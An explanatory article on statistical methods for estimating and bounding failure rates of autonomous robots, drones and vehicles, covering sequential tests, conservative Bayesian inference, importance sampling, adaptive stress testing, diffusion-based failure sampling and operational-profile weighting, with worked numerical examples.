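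A later version of the towel-folding robot's controller succeeded in 92% of 50 trials, compared with 56% for an earlier one. STEP would have detected the difference after 19 to 23 trials of each version. In another task, STEP could not distinguish success rates of 59% and 68% after 100 trials each. A test with a fixed number of trials would have needed about 450 of each for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size. Stopping early therefore saves the most trials when the difference is large.

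Some sequential methods do not need a maximum number of trials. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present one called N-SCORE, which works like a series of bets. The evidence score *X* starts at 1. After each pair of trials, the program updates it to

*X* × [1 + ξ(*r*₁ − *r*₀)],

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the results of the new and old controllers, on a scale from 0 to 1, and ξ is the size of the bet, also from 0 to 1. If the new controller is no better, the score has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it will ever reach 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore check the score after every trial and declare an improvement as soon as it reaches 20.

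The same idea works for a single failure rate. Suppose a team wants to show that a drone fails on fewer than 1% of runs, and hopes that the true rate is 0.2%. After each run, the team multiplies the score by the probability of the result at 0.2% divided by its probability at 1%. This factor is 0.998 / 0.99 ≈ 1.008 for a success and 0.002 / 0.01 = 0.2 for a failure. With no failures, the score reaches 20 after 373 runs, whereas a fixed plan needs 299. The extra 74 runs are needed because the team can continue after a failure, and each failure then requires about 200 more clean runs.

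N-SCORE also allows partial credit, so a robot that completes five of six steps scores higher than one that never moves. In a set of simulated household tasks, N-SCORE reduced the number of trials from 2,000 to 598, while STEP, which uses only success or failure, needed 1,280. On real robots, N-SCORE needed 286 of a possible 500 trials, compared with 376 for STEP.

Partial credit would suit the drone, because its distance from the tree contains more information than "success" or "failure". But the method compares average scores, and a better average does not guarantee fewer accidents. A drone that usually passes far from trees but occasionally hits one could have a better average than a drone that always passes 0.3 metres away. N-SCORE and STEP also require independent trials.

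### Conservative Bayesian inference

Running 3 million clean tests is often impossible, but engineers usually know something about a controller before testing it. They may have results from similar systems or evidence about how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian inference can combine such evidence with test results. It starts with a prior distribution, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it as results arrive. However, few people could justify a complete prior for a new controller.

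Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to specify only part of a prior distribution. The assessor might say, "I am 90% confident that the failure rate is no higher than the developers' goal." Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least support to the claim being assessed. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) describes this as being as critical of the software as the evidence allows.

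Let *a* be the assessor's confidence that the failure rate meets the goal *g*, and let *b* be the higher rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After *n* clean runs, the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs is

*a*(1 − *g*)^*n* / [*a*(1 − *g*)^*n* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)^*n*].

The pessimistic prior behind this formula assumes that a good controller only just meets the goal, and that a bad one is only just worse than *b*, so it could easily produce clean runs by luck. With *a* at 90%, a goal of 0.1% and a claim of 1%, 95% confidence takes 83 clean runs instead of 299. With *a* at 50%, it takes 326. The number of runs depends heavily on the prior belief, so the saving is only as good as the evidence for that belief. An *a* of 90% would be hard to defend for a newly trained neural network that has flown only in a simulator.

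A failure greatly increases the number of clean runs this method requires. Suppose the assessor with 90% confidence also considers any failure rate below 0.01% impossible, and one run fails. The most pessimistic prior then gives a good controller a failure rate of 0.01%, which makes a failure from it very unlikely. The failure is therefore strong evidence against the controller, and returning to 95% confidence takes 538 clean runs in total.

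The type of failure can matter even more. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of an automated car's safety monitor, which can either raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who takes the type of error into account needs about 10 trillion further correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, about a thousand times as many as an assessor who records only that one failure occurred.

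The difference arises because a good monitor might almost never make this particular error. If the assessor cannot rule out that a good monitor would never make it, a single such error reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. The method is conservative only with respect to the information supplied, so leaving out the failure type can make the result too optimistic even though the method always chooses the most pessimistic prior.

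If an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more clean tests can eventually lower confidence. Salako and Zhao consider an assessor who sees a 5% chance that failures cluster. As clean tests accumulate, the guaranteed confidence rises to a peak and then falls towards zero. If the tests were independent, a system with any failure rate above zero would eventually fail, so an extremely long clean record starts to suggest that the tests are repeating one another. At that point, more tests of the same kind do not help, and the team has to investigate whether the tests are too easy, too similar or missing failures.

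## Sampling aimed at rare failures

Estimating the probability of a rare failure by counting how often it occurs in simulation takes millions of runs. Engineers can avoid most of those runs by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than in service.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. Success at one is easy to mistake for success at another. A single simulated crash proves that the vehicle can crash, but it does not establish whether the failure rate meets a requirement, as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) stresses.

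### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates a probability from deliberately biased runs and corrects for the bias afterwards. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of the conditions *x* in service, and let *I*(*x*) be 1 if a run under those conditions fails and 0 if it succeeds. The failure probability is

*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) d*x*.

Now suppose engineers draw the conditions from another density, *q*(*x*), which favours failures. Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the integral unchanged:

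*P* = ∫ *I*(*x*) [*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)] *q*(*x*) d*x*.

This is the average of *I*(*x*) *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over draws from *q*, so *N* biased runs give the estimate

*P* ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ).

Each run is weighted by *p*/*q*, where *p* is the probability of its conditions in service and *q* is their probability in the test. If a condition is 1,000 times as common in the test as in service, a failure under that condition counts as a thousandth of a failure. The method requires *q* to be above zero for all conditions in which a failure could occur in service.

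If a vehicle crashes whenever a single noise value drawn from a standard normal distribution exceeds 4, the probability *p* of a crash is about 3.2 in 100,000. Estimating *p* by plain counting with a typical error of 10% requires 100(1 − *p*)/*p* runs, or about 3.2 million.

Suppose the engineers instead draw the noise from a normal distribution centred on 4. About half of the runs now fail, and each failure has the weight

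*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) = e^(8 − 4*x*).

A failure at exactly 4 therefore counts as about 1/3,000 of a failure. The average squared weight, counting successes as zero, is e¹⁶ × P(noise > 8) ≈ 5.5 × 10⁻⁹, or 5.5 times *P*². Subtracting 1 from 5.5 gives a relative variance of 4.5 per run, so the typical relative error is √(4.5/*N*), which falls to 10% at 450 runs.

An ideal sampler would produce only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every run would then have weight *P*, so one run would give the exact answer. Nobody can build this sampler without already knowing *P*, but several of the methods below try to approximate it. A poor approximation can be worse than plain simulation. Owen (2018) notes in *Monte Carlo* that importance sampling can make an intractable problem easy but can also give an estimate with infinite variance.

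### A failure region that the sampler misses

If the vehicle also crashes when the noise falls below −4, the true failure probability doubles to about 6.3 in 100,000. The sampler is centred on 4, so it draws a value below −4 only about once in 1.6 quadrillion runs. Its 450 runs will still give an estimate near 3.2 in 100,000, with a calculated error of about 10%, and nothing in the results will show that the estimate is half the true value.

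The estimator is still mathematically unbiased, but that doesn't help here. Its long-run average is correct only because the rare draw below −4 would have a weight of more than 26 billion. With the second region included, reducing the true error to 10% would take about 10¹⁷ runs.

*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result, in which the missed region can be the more likely one. For example, if the second region begins at −3, the true probability is about 138 in 100,000, but the same sampler still gives an estimate of 3.2 in 100,000.

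If the engineers know about both failure regions, they can solve the problem by sampling from a mixture of distributions. Drawing half the runs from a normal distribution centred on 4 and half from one centred on −4 again gives a 10% error with about 450 runs. Arief and colleagues prove that such mixtures work more generally if they include the most likely failure point of every separate region. The main difficulty is finding all the regions, which is much the same problem as completing a list of loss scenarios.

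### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way to make a system fail. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues argue in *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) that likelihood matters because some failure is almost always possible. For example, another driver can always swerve into a car's lane at the last moment, whatever the car's software does.

The method uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that controls disturbances, such as wind, sensor errors or the movements of other vehicles, while the system under test acts normally.

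1. At each time step, the adversary chooses a disturbance, and the simulator advances.
2. The adversary receives the logarithm of that disturbance's probability density as a reward, so unlikely disturbances cost it more.
3. If the run ends in a failure, the adversary receives a fixed bonus. Otherwise it receives a penalty equal to the miss distance, which measures how far the run was from failing.
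4. Over many runs, the adversary learns which disturbances earn the highest total reward.

Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the densities, so once the adversary has learned to cause failures, it can raise its reward only by making them more likely. Suppose a crash requires errors that add up to 4 over four time steps, and each error is standard normal. Four errors of 1 have a joint density about 400 times that of one error of 4 and three of 0. The adversary should therefore learn to apply small, steady errors instead of a single large one.

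The adversary searches only for the most likely combination of errors that leads to failure, so the density of that path is not the failure probability. In this example, about 2.3% of ordinary runs fail, through countless combinations of errors.

Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, to find likely near-collisions between two or three aircraft. Their program could not observe the prototypes' internal state, so it controlled only the simulator's random seeds and replayed promising sequences of them. They also searched for encounters in which ACAS X failed but its predecessor, TCAS, did not. *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and found failures that were more likely to occur by using deep reinforcement learning instead of the earlier tree search.

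The most likely failure is also a good place to centre an importance sampler. In the one-region example, a perfect stress test would return a noise value of 4, the value on which the 450-run sampler was centred. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, use an adversary to inform sampling in this way. But with failure regions at both 4 and −4, a sampler centred on only one of them would miss the other, and with it half the failure probability.

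### Diffusion-based failure sampling

In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) try to sample the whole range of failures in proportion to their likelihood. They use a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic sequences of disturbances by removing the noise in small steps.

1. The program draws disturbances from the assumed distribution, simulates them and gives each run a robustness score, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.
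2. It sets a threshold that the least robust runs, perhaps the bottom half, fall below.
3. It trains the diffusion model to generate disturbances for a requested robustness score.
4. It requests scores between the threshold and outright failure, simulates the results and records their actual scores.
5. It lowers the threshold, retrains the model on the runs below it, and repeats until the threshold reaches failure.

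Delecki and colleagues compared the method with stress testing and with the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly fits a simple distribution to the runs closest to failure. One test used a simulated lunar lander that could drift off its pad to the left or right. To get a reference set of failures, they ran two billion plain simulations, the equivalent of 520 days on one processor core. The failure rate was 5.6 in 10 million.

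| Method | Generated runs that failed | Reference failures with a similar generated run |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion sampling | 67% | 88% |
| Stress testing | 91% | 3% |
| Cross-entropy method | 0% | None |

Stress testing caused the most failures but covered hardly any of the ways the lander could fail. In the team's test of an F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, diffusion sampling covered 98% of the reference failures and stress testing covered 0.2%.

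*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) found a related problem in one driving scenario, where the cross-entropy method drew too few failures from two outlying groups and too many from a rare group between them. Ranking the failure modes by their share of the samples would have given the wrong order.

### Subset simulation

Subset simulation is designed to estimate the probability itself. It breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events, such as a drone coming within two metres of a tree, then one metre, then half a metre, and finally hitting it. The failure probability is the product of the probabilities of these steps:

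*P* = P(level 1) × P(level 2 given level 1) × … × P(failure given the last level).

The program starts with ordinary runs and sets the first level so that, for example, the 10% closest to failure reach it. It then makes small random changes to those runs and keeps a change only if the changed run still reaches the level. This produces a full set of new runs beyond the level, which the program uses to set the next one. If the simulator can pause and restart, the program can instead copy each run when it reaches a level and continue the copies with fresh randomness, as López and Azarbahram do.

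For noise above 4, the levels would be as follows:

| Noise above | Share of the previous level's runs | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1.28 | 10% | 10% |
| 2.33 | 10% | 1% |
| 3.09 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 3.72 | 10% | 0.01% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.0032% |

With *M* runs at each level and a probability *p*ₖ of passing level *k*, López and Azarbahram give the approximate relative variance as

Σ (1 − *p*ₖ) / (*p*ₖ*M*).

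Here that is about 38/*M*, so a 10% error takes about 3,800 runs per level, or 19,000 in total. The real number would be higher, because runs made by changing earlier ones resemble each other. That is far more than the importance sampler's 450 runs, but subset simulation works without knowing beforehand that failures begin at 4.

The method needs a good measure of closeness to failure. If the program measures closeness by how high the noise value is, each level moves the samples further from the failures below −4. The program would find both failure regions if it used the absolute value of the noise instead. For a drone, distance from a tree would be a poor measure of closeness to crashes that begin with a motor stopping in open air.

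### A commercial self-driving truck

Researchers had tried stress testing and diffusion sampling mainly on simple driving programs. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues applied both to a commercial truck's driving system, which they treated as a black box. The truck company Torc Robotics supported the work. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts into the truck's lane on a highway while errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

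The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero. Their standard deviations grow with the vehicle's distance ahead (*x*) and to the side (*y*):

lengthwise: 0.02*x* + 1

sideways: 0.00625*y* + 0.2.

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, typical sensor errors would be 2 metres lengthwise and about 0.23 metres sideways. Warner and colleagues chose these values as an upper limit on acceptable sensor error and did not measure a real sensor, so any result depends on how closely a real sensor's errors match that limit.

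| | Plain simulation | Stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | About 3% |
| Average log-probability of the noise | Not given | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average severity | None | 165 | 115 |
| Computing cost per collision | None | $0.02 | $0.52 |

The severity score is the squared relative speed at impact, so these averages correspond to roughly 13 and 11 metres per second. Stress testing found faster collisions, but the noise that caused them was much less likely. If the logarithms are natural, the gap of about 1,380 means the density was lower by a factor of around 10⁵⁹⁹. Differences in run length may explain some of the gap. Even so, stress testing did poorly at finding the most likely failure, which is its purpose.

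Diffusion sampling caused collisions in only nine runs, compared with two-thirds of runs in the lander test. One reason is probably that Warner and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 runs, while Delecki and colleagues allowed 100,000 for the lander. An undertrained model may also stay close to the original noise, which would help explain why its noise looked so ordinary.

Warner and colleagues classed four of the nine collisions as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, and blamed the planning software for the other five. This distinction is weaker than it looks, because braking late can turn an avoidable collision into an unavoidable one, and the required braking passed the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact on average. Another ten runs were near misses.

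Stress testing also converged on one pattern. To study it, the team applied principal component analysis to 300 of the collisions that stress testing had found. This method finds the main ways in which examples differ and describes each example with a few numbers. The team used these numbers to group the collisions into three clusters, then reversed the calculation to get a typical noise sequence for each cluster. Replaying these sequences caused collisions in every scenario they tested.

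The three clusters are closer to versions of one failure mode than to the three separate modes the team describes. The sideways errors followed much the same pattern throughout, and the clusters came mainly from differences in the lengthwise errors. The clustering method also returns as many groups as the analyst requests. The analysis included none of the diffusion model's collisions, so the clusters leave out the more likely failures.

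Sideways error seems to matter more to the outcome than lengthwise error, although Warner and colleagues infer the opposite because lengthwise error varies more. If every collision has the same sideways error while the lengthwise error varies, the sideways error is probably the necessary one. Warner and colleagues also found that a leftward error was needed to cause a collision, which supports this.

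### Why neither percentage is the truck's failure rate

The 94.6% figure is how often a trained adversary caused a crash, and it depends heavily on the adversary's settings. In the team's preliminary trials with the same truck and scenario, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.001 cut the collision rate from 96% to 3%. The diffusion model's 3% was likewise measured with noise that the model had learned to make dangerous.

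In the earlier example, half of the importance sampler's runs failed, and weighting corrected for the gap between that fraction and the true rate of 0.0032%. Warner and colleagues call their methods importance sampling, but they never apply the weights, and they do not estimate the truck's failure rate. Their only direct evidence about that rate is the 2,000 plain runs without a collision, which by the rule of three put it below about 0.15% per run for this scenario and noise.

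The likelihood scores do not show how often failures occur. The diffusion model's collisions involved noise about as likely as ordinary noise, yet plain simulation found no collisions. This can happen when only a tiny share of the possible noise sequences cause a collision. Similarly, 20 heads in a row is exactly as likely as any other particular sequence of 20 coin tosses, but it turns up only about once in a million attempts because there are so many other sequences.

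Weighting the stress-test runs might not help much either. Their noise was so unlikely that they would probably add almost nothing to the total, and the estimate would miss any collisions outside the adversary's pattern. A perfect diffusion sampler would give the share of collisions each failure mode causes, but converting those shares into rates would still require the overall collision rate.

### Covering several modes, with a guarantee

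Recent methods are designed to keep a sampler from settling on one failure mode. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine subset simulation with several samplers that adapt separately. They tested this method on a formula with three failure regions and a failure probability of 0.35%. With 200 samples per round, four samplers had a typical error of 16%, compared with 73% for an older method with a single sampler. With only two samplers for the three regions, the error was 21% even at 400 samples per round.

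An analyst rarely knows how many samplers to use. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations*, start with 20 and let the program remove the redundant ones. They also mix in a distribution that produces extreme values more often, and reduce its share as the search proceeds. This makes a distant failure region easier to find early in the search, but does not guarantee that the program finds it.

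In *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025) train a network to convert complicated simulation results into a simpler form, where separate failure regions are easier to cover. Their sampler then draws from the network instead of the simulator, so the estimate will omit any failure that the network has not learned to represent.

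None of these three methods puts a guaranteed upper limit on the failure rate after a fixed number of runs. Dietrich and colleagues provide one. They draw a share α of the runs from a sampler aimed at failures and the rest from the ordinary distribution. No weight can then exceed *W* = 1/(1 − α). If *Z* is the weighted estimate, *V* the variance of the weighted results and β the permitted chance of error, then with confidence 1 − β

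*P* ≤ *Z* + √[2*V* ln(2/β) / *N*] + 7*W* ln(2/β) / [3(*N* − 1)].

The guarantee holds even if the sampler misses a failure region. In the example with regions at 4 and −4, suppose half of 450 runs come from the sampler centred on 4 and half from the ordinary distribution. The 95% limit on the failure rate is then about 3.8%. This limit is correct, unlike the seemingly precise estimate of 3.2 in 100,000, but it is about 600 times the true rate.

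Because of the last term, the limit at 95% confidence cannot fall below about 8.6/*N*, whereas the rule of three gives 3/*N* after *N* plain runs with no failures. The method is more useful when failures are common enough for random variation to be the main problem. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise-control system with a failure rate of 0.85% and a quadrotor with a rate of about 1.37%. For the quadrotor, a million runs gave a limit of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from plain counting, even though the learned failure region left out some failures.

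Arief and colleagues obtain an upper limit on the failure probability another way. They train a classifier to draw a boundary that encloses every failure, then estimate the probability of everything inside it. Their guarantee assumes that increasing the disturbances never turns a failure into a success. The two-region example violates this assumption, since raising the noise from −4 to 0 prevents the crash.

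### From a failure mode to a loss scenario

A cluster of similar crashes is still only a pattern of behaviour. To connect it to STPA, an analyst has to identify the unsafe control action (UCA) and explain why it occurred. For the truck, this could take four steps:

1. Name the hazard, which is that the truck does not keep a safe distance from a vehicle cutting in.
2. Compare the truck's commands with the true positions to find the UCA, such as braking too late when a vehicle is entering the lane.
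3. Replay the run without the sideways error, then without the lengthwise error, to find out which one the collision depends on.
4. Look for a fault that could produce such an error in a real truck.

If removing the error prevents the collision, the crash fits the class that Thomas calls unsafe feedback, because the position input did not show a vehicle that was entering the lane. If the truck had enough correct information to brake and still did not, explaining the crash also requires a controller scenario.

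A delay in the sensor data is one possible cause. If the other vehicle moves sideways at 1 metre per second and the data are half a second old, the truck places it half a metre too far towards the lane it came from. Such a run is extremely unlikely under the noise model, which assumes that the errors at each time step are independent, but a single delay would produce all of them. The likelihood of the scenario therefore depends on how often the delay occurs, which an STPA analyst would ask about and the noise model leaves out.

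Once every failed run has a label, importance sampling can estimate each loss scenario separately:

P(scenario *m*) ≈ (1/*N*) Σ *I*ₘ(*x*ᵢ) *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ),

where *I*ₘ is 1 only for failures that occurred through scenario *m*.

Nobody appears to have carried out the whole process. Warner and colleagues do not link their clusters to STPA. Senczyszyn and colleagues, *STPA-RL*, and Innes and colleagues each cover part of the process in simulation, but none uses weighted runs to estimate how often a loss scenario would occur in service.

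## From simulation to operation

Senczyszyn and colleagues chose the wind speeds for their simulated drone, so their failure rates alone don't show how often a delivery drone would fail in use. To estimate that, an analyst has to weight the failure rate under each simulated condition by how often the condition occurs in operation.

### Weighting the drone's results

Suppose the drone encounters half of its trees in calm air and 2% in the strongest wind. The frequencies below are invented, but the failure rates come from the simulated flights.

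| Wind (m/s) | Share of tree encounters | Failure rate | Contribution (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 0 |
| 2.25 | 25% | 0% | 0 |
| 4.5 | 15% | 5% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 8% | 45% | 3.6 |
| 18 | 2% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Total | 100% | | 5.55 |

The drone would fail at about 5.6% of trees. A plain average of the five failure rates would be 22%, because it gives gales the same weight as calm air. If the company grounded the drone in winds of 9 metres per second or more, the rate would fall to 0.75 / 0.90 ≈ 0.8%, with no change to the controller.

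The two gentlest winds add nothing to the total because the drone never failed in them. But with only 20 flights at each, either true failure rate could be as high as 13.9%. If both were, they would add 0.75 × 13.9 ≈ 10 points and bring the total to about 16%. That case is pessimistic, since only one in 400 sets of 40 flights would then be free of failures. But calm air alone, at its upper limit, would add 7 points, more than the whole estimate.

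The failure rate in the strongest wind could be anywhere from 36% to 81%, but that wind is so rare that it adds only 0.7 to 1.6 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A team should therefore fly in strong wind to find failures, but mostly in calm air to estimate the overall rate. In calm air, 299 flights without a failure would lower the upper bound on calm air's contribution from 7 points to 0.5.

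Wind is only one part of the operational profile. In calm air, the drone failed at 2 of 20 clusters of three trees. If such clusters made up a fifth of its calm-air obstacles, they would add another percentage point to the failure rate.

### Why finding more faults may not lower risk much

Zhao and colleagues put the same calculation in a general form for self-driving cars. They define the probability of failure per scenario, θ, as the chance that the car fails in a scenario drawn at random from its operational profile. If the scenarios fall into groups,

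θ = Σ θᵢ × Opᵢ,

where θᵢ is the failure probability in group *i* and Opᵢ is that group's share of all scenarios in use. "Failure" can mean a crash, a near miss or any other event the assessor cares about.

A car's operational design domain lists its permitted conditions, and an operational profile adds how often each one occurs. These frequencies are hard to estimate, and they change as cities build and repair roads. Within each group, testers tend to pick the hardest cases, so estimating θᵢ requires importance weights.

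Because of this weighting, a team can find and repair many faults yet barely reduce the risk. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only once in 5,000 years on average. Over 50 years, repairing 100 such faults would prevent about one failure, while repairing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent about ten.

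Zhao and colleagues use a simple model to compare two ways of finding faults. In mileage testing, the car meets scenarios as often as it would in normal use. In scenario testing, the team divides the conditions into groups and tests each group. The model has one fault, with failure probability *q*, and the team repairs it as soon as it causes a failure. After *t* mileage tests, the expected failure probability is

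*q*(1 − *q*)^*t*.

After scenario testing, it is *q* multiplied by the chance that every test missed the fault.

Suppose a team splits 1,000 tests evenly among 100 groups of scenarios, running ten on each. A fault affects only one group, where it causes a failure in 10% of runs.

| Affected group's share of driving | Failure rate before testing | Chance that mileage testing misses the fault | Chance that scenario testing misses it |
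|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 90% | 35% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 37% | 35% |
| 20% | 2% | Almost zero | 35% |

Scenario testing does better when the affected group is rarer on the road than in the test plan, and mileage testing does better when the group is more common on the road. In the first row, scenario testing lowers the expected failure rate by an extra 0.006 percentage points, but in the last row it leaves an expected 0.7 points that mileage testing would have removed. Severity could reverse the preference for mileage testing, for example if the rare failure kills a pedestrian and the common one scrapes a kerb.

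If the fault is spread evenly over all the groups, scenario testing does better only when its tests expose the fault more often than ordinary driving does. Testers choose difficult cases for this reason. The model also assumes that a repair always works and never introduces a new fault, which is doubtful when the repair means retraining a neural network.

### When the simulator is wrong

All the drone's published flights took place in a simulator. Zhao and colleagues divide the gap between a simulated failure rate and a real one into random variation in the simulated runs, random variation in the real runs, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the random variation, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator. If the simulated gusts are too gentle, for example, simulating more flights will make the estimated failure rate more precise but won't correct it.

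A simulator passes a proposed test called risk estimation fidelity if risk estimates from simulation and from real scenarios differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, with a chosen level of confidence. In an invented example, a car has 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4%. The tolerance is two percentage points and the required confidence is 95%.

| Simulation | Near misses | Confidence that the estimates are within two points |
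|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 (2.25%) | 83% |
| More runs | 102 in 4,000 (2.55%) | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 (2.9%) | Just over 95% |

The improved simulator passes, so Zhao and colleagues run it 50,000 times and get a rate of 2.83%. Allowing for the tolerance, they put the real rate between 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence.

But the 500 real scenarios alone give a range of about 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence level, so adding the 50,000 simulated runs has made the answer less precise. Changing the numbers would not help, because the tolerance can never be smaller than the random error in the real tests, and adding it to the simulated result puts all of that error back. Zhao and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and say that this last step needs better models. In its present form, the test is useful for catching a badly biased simulator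 but not for making an estimate more precise.

A simulator can also match the real failure rate for the wrong reasons. If a simulated drone hits 5% of trees because it turns too late, and the real one hits 5% because it turns too weakly, the overall rates would match perfectly. To detect this, STPA users would need to compare the rates for each loss scenario, which takes many more real flights. Zhao and colleagues also suggest treating false alarms and missed hazards differently. A simulated failure that never happens on the road wastes some work, but a hazard missing from the simulator could be catastrophic.

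### Risk that changes during a drive

An operational profile gives an average over all conditions, but a vehicle faces one set of conditions at a time. *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021) estimates risk continuously during a drive. Its calculation is based on a bow-tie diagram, which has an unwanted event in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right, and barriers between them that can stop one event from leading to the next.

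In their main example, the cause is a vehicle or pedestrian in the car's path. The first barrier is the neural network that normally drives the car. If it does not respond properly, an automatic emergency brake has to take over, and if that fails too, the car crashes. The crash rate, also called the hazard rate, is

λ = rate of obstructions × P(network fails) × P(emergency brake fails).

Each factor depends on the current weather, any faults in the car, and monitors that detect when the network's input looks unlike its training data. For instance, the emergency brake becomes less reliable as rain gets heavier and does not work at all if the radar has failed.

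Suppose an obstruction appears every two minutes. In clear weather, the network mishandles 2% of obstructions and the emergency brake fails in 5% of those cases, so the crash rate λ is 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.0005 crashes per minute. If heavy rain raises the two failure probabilities to 10% and 30%, λ rises 30-fold to 0.015, and the chance of a crash within five minutes rises from 0.25% to 7.2%. The car could respond by slowing down or stopping.

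Hartsell and colleagues learned the probabilities from runs in the CARLA driving simulator. Over 600 simulated drives, their risk estimates correlated strongly with collisions, and each calculation took 0.3 milliseconds. The correlation shows that the method can distinguish risky drives from safe ones, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

The formula also assumes that the barriers fail independently once the current conditions are known. Rain that weakens both barriers does not violate this assumption, because rain is one of those conditions. Mud that covers both the camera and the radar would violate it if no monitor detected the mud. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that a bow-tie diagram describes simple chains of events, not complex interactions. STPA was designed to find accidents that arise from such interactions.

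The following year, *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used the hazard rate to search for dangerous driving scenes. High-risk scenes made up 83% and 92% of those its two search methods produced, compared with 56% to 71% for three standard methods. A scene's score combined the estimated hazard rate with the car's actual mistakes, such as running a red light. A scene could therefore count as high-risk even if nothing went wrong, so these percentages are not accident rates.

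A scene counted as "high-risk" if its score exceeded the 95th percentile of scores in an earlier set of calibration scenes. About 5% of the calibration scenes should have exceeded that threshold, but 66% of the randomly chosen test scenes did. Ramakrishna and colleagues had learned their barrier probabilities from the calibration scenes, so they seem to have applied those probabilities in much harsher conditions.

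Two works from 2025 also let risk vary with the conditions, but mainly to assess a car before its release. One is BMW's framework, described below. The other, *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025), models a drive as a sequence of eight states. Each state specifies whether the car is at an intersection or between intersections, moving fast or slowly, and braking for a hazard or not. An accident can happen only in a braking state, for example because the car overlooks the hazard or detects it late. Simulating many drives shows which conditions produce the most accidents.

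The rates of moving between states come from recordings of human drivers, and some look wrong. Drivers moving fast through an intersection left that state 3,111 times, but only twice by starting to brake for a hazard while still fast and in the intersection. Yet this change has the highest rate of the seven possible, apparently because Popov and colleagues based each rate on how quickly the change happened, not how often. If the seven changes compete in the simulation, as the description suggests, this one would make up about a quarter of exits from that state instead of less than 0.1%. The conditions would then have the wrong weights, even if the failure probabilities within them were correct.

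### BMW's estimate for a traffic-jam system

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives a car in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and allows the driver to look away from the road. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* describes the method BMW used to estimate the system's risk before release. The numbers in the paper's examples are illustrative and are not results from the real system.

For each hazardous situation that arises briefly and at random, the engineers calculate

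injury rate = rate of the situation × P(dangerous behaviour) × P(collision) × P(injury).

In the main example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the car's lane. Data from customers' cars indicate that this happens once every 50 hours. If the system never reacted, the car would always collide, and one collision in ten would be fatal, so a fatal crash would occur every 500 hours. To keep the rate of fatal crashes below one per billion hours, the system must fail in fewer than one in two million encounters.

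Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track. The framework's solution is to give the car three separate detection channels, using camera, radar and lidar, and to brake when at least two of them detect the obstacle. Suppose that in 1,000 track tests the channels miss the obstacle zero, one and two times. The framework estimates each failure probability as

(failures + 1) / (tests + 2),

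which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the channels fail independently, the chance that at least two miss the same obstacle is about 1.1 in 100,000. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 encounters without a failure, so the design reduces the necessary testing by a factor of 100. Even so, the result is 22 times the permitted rate.

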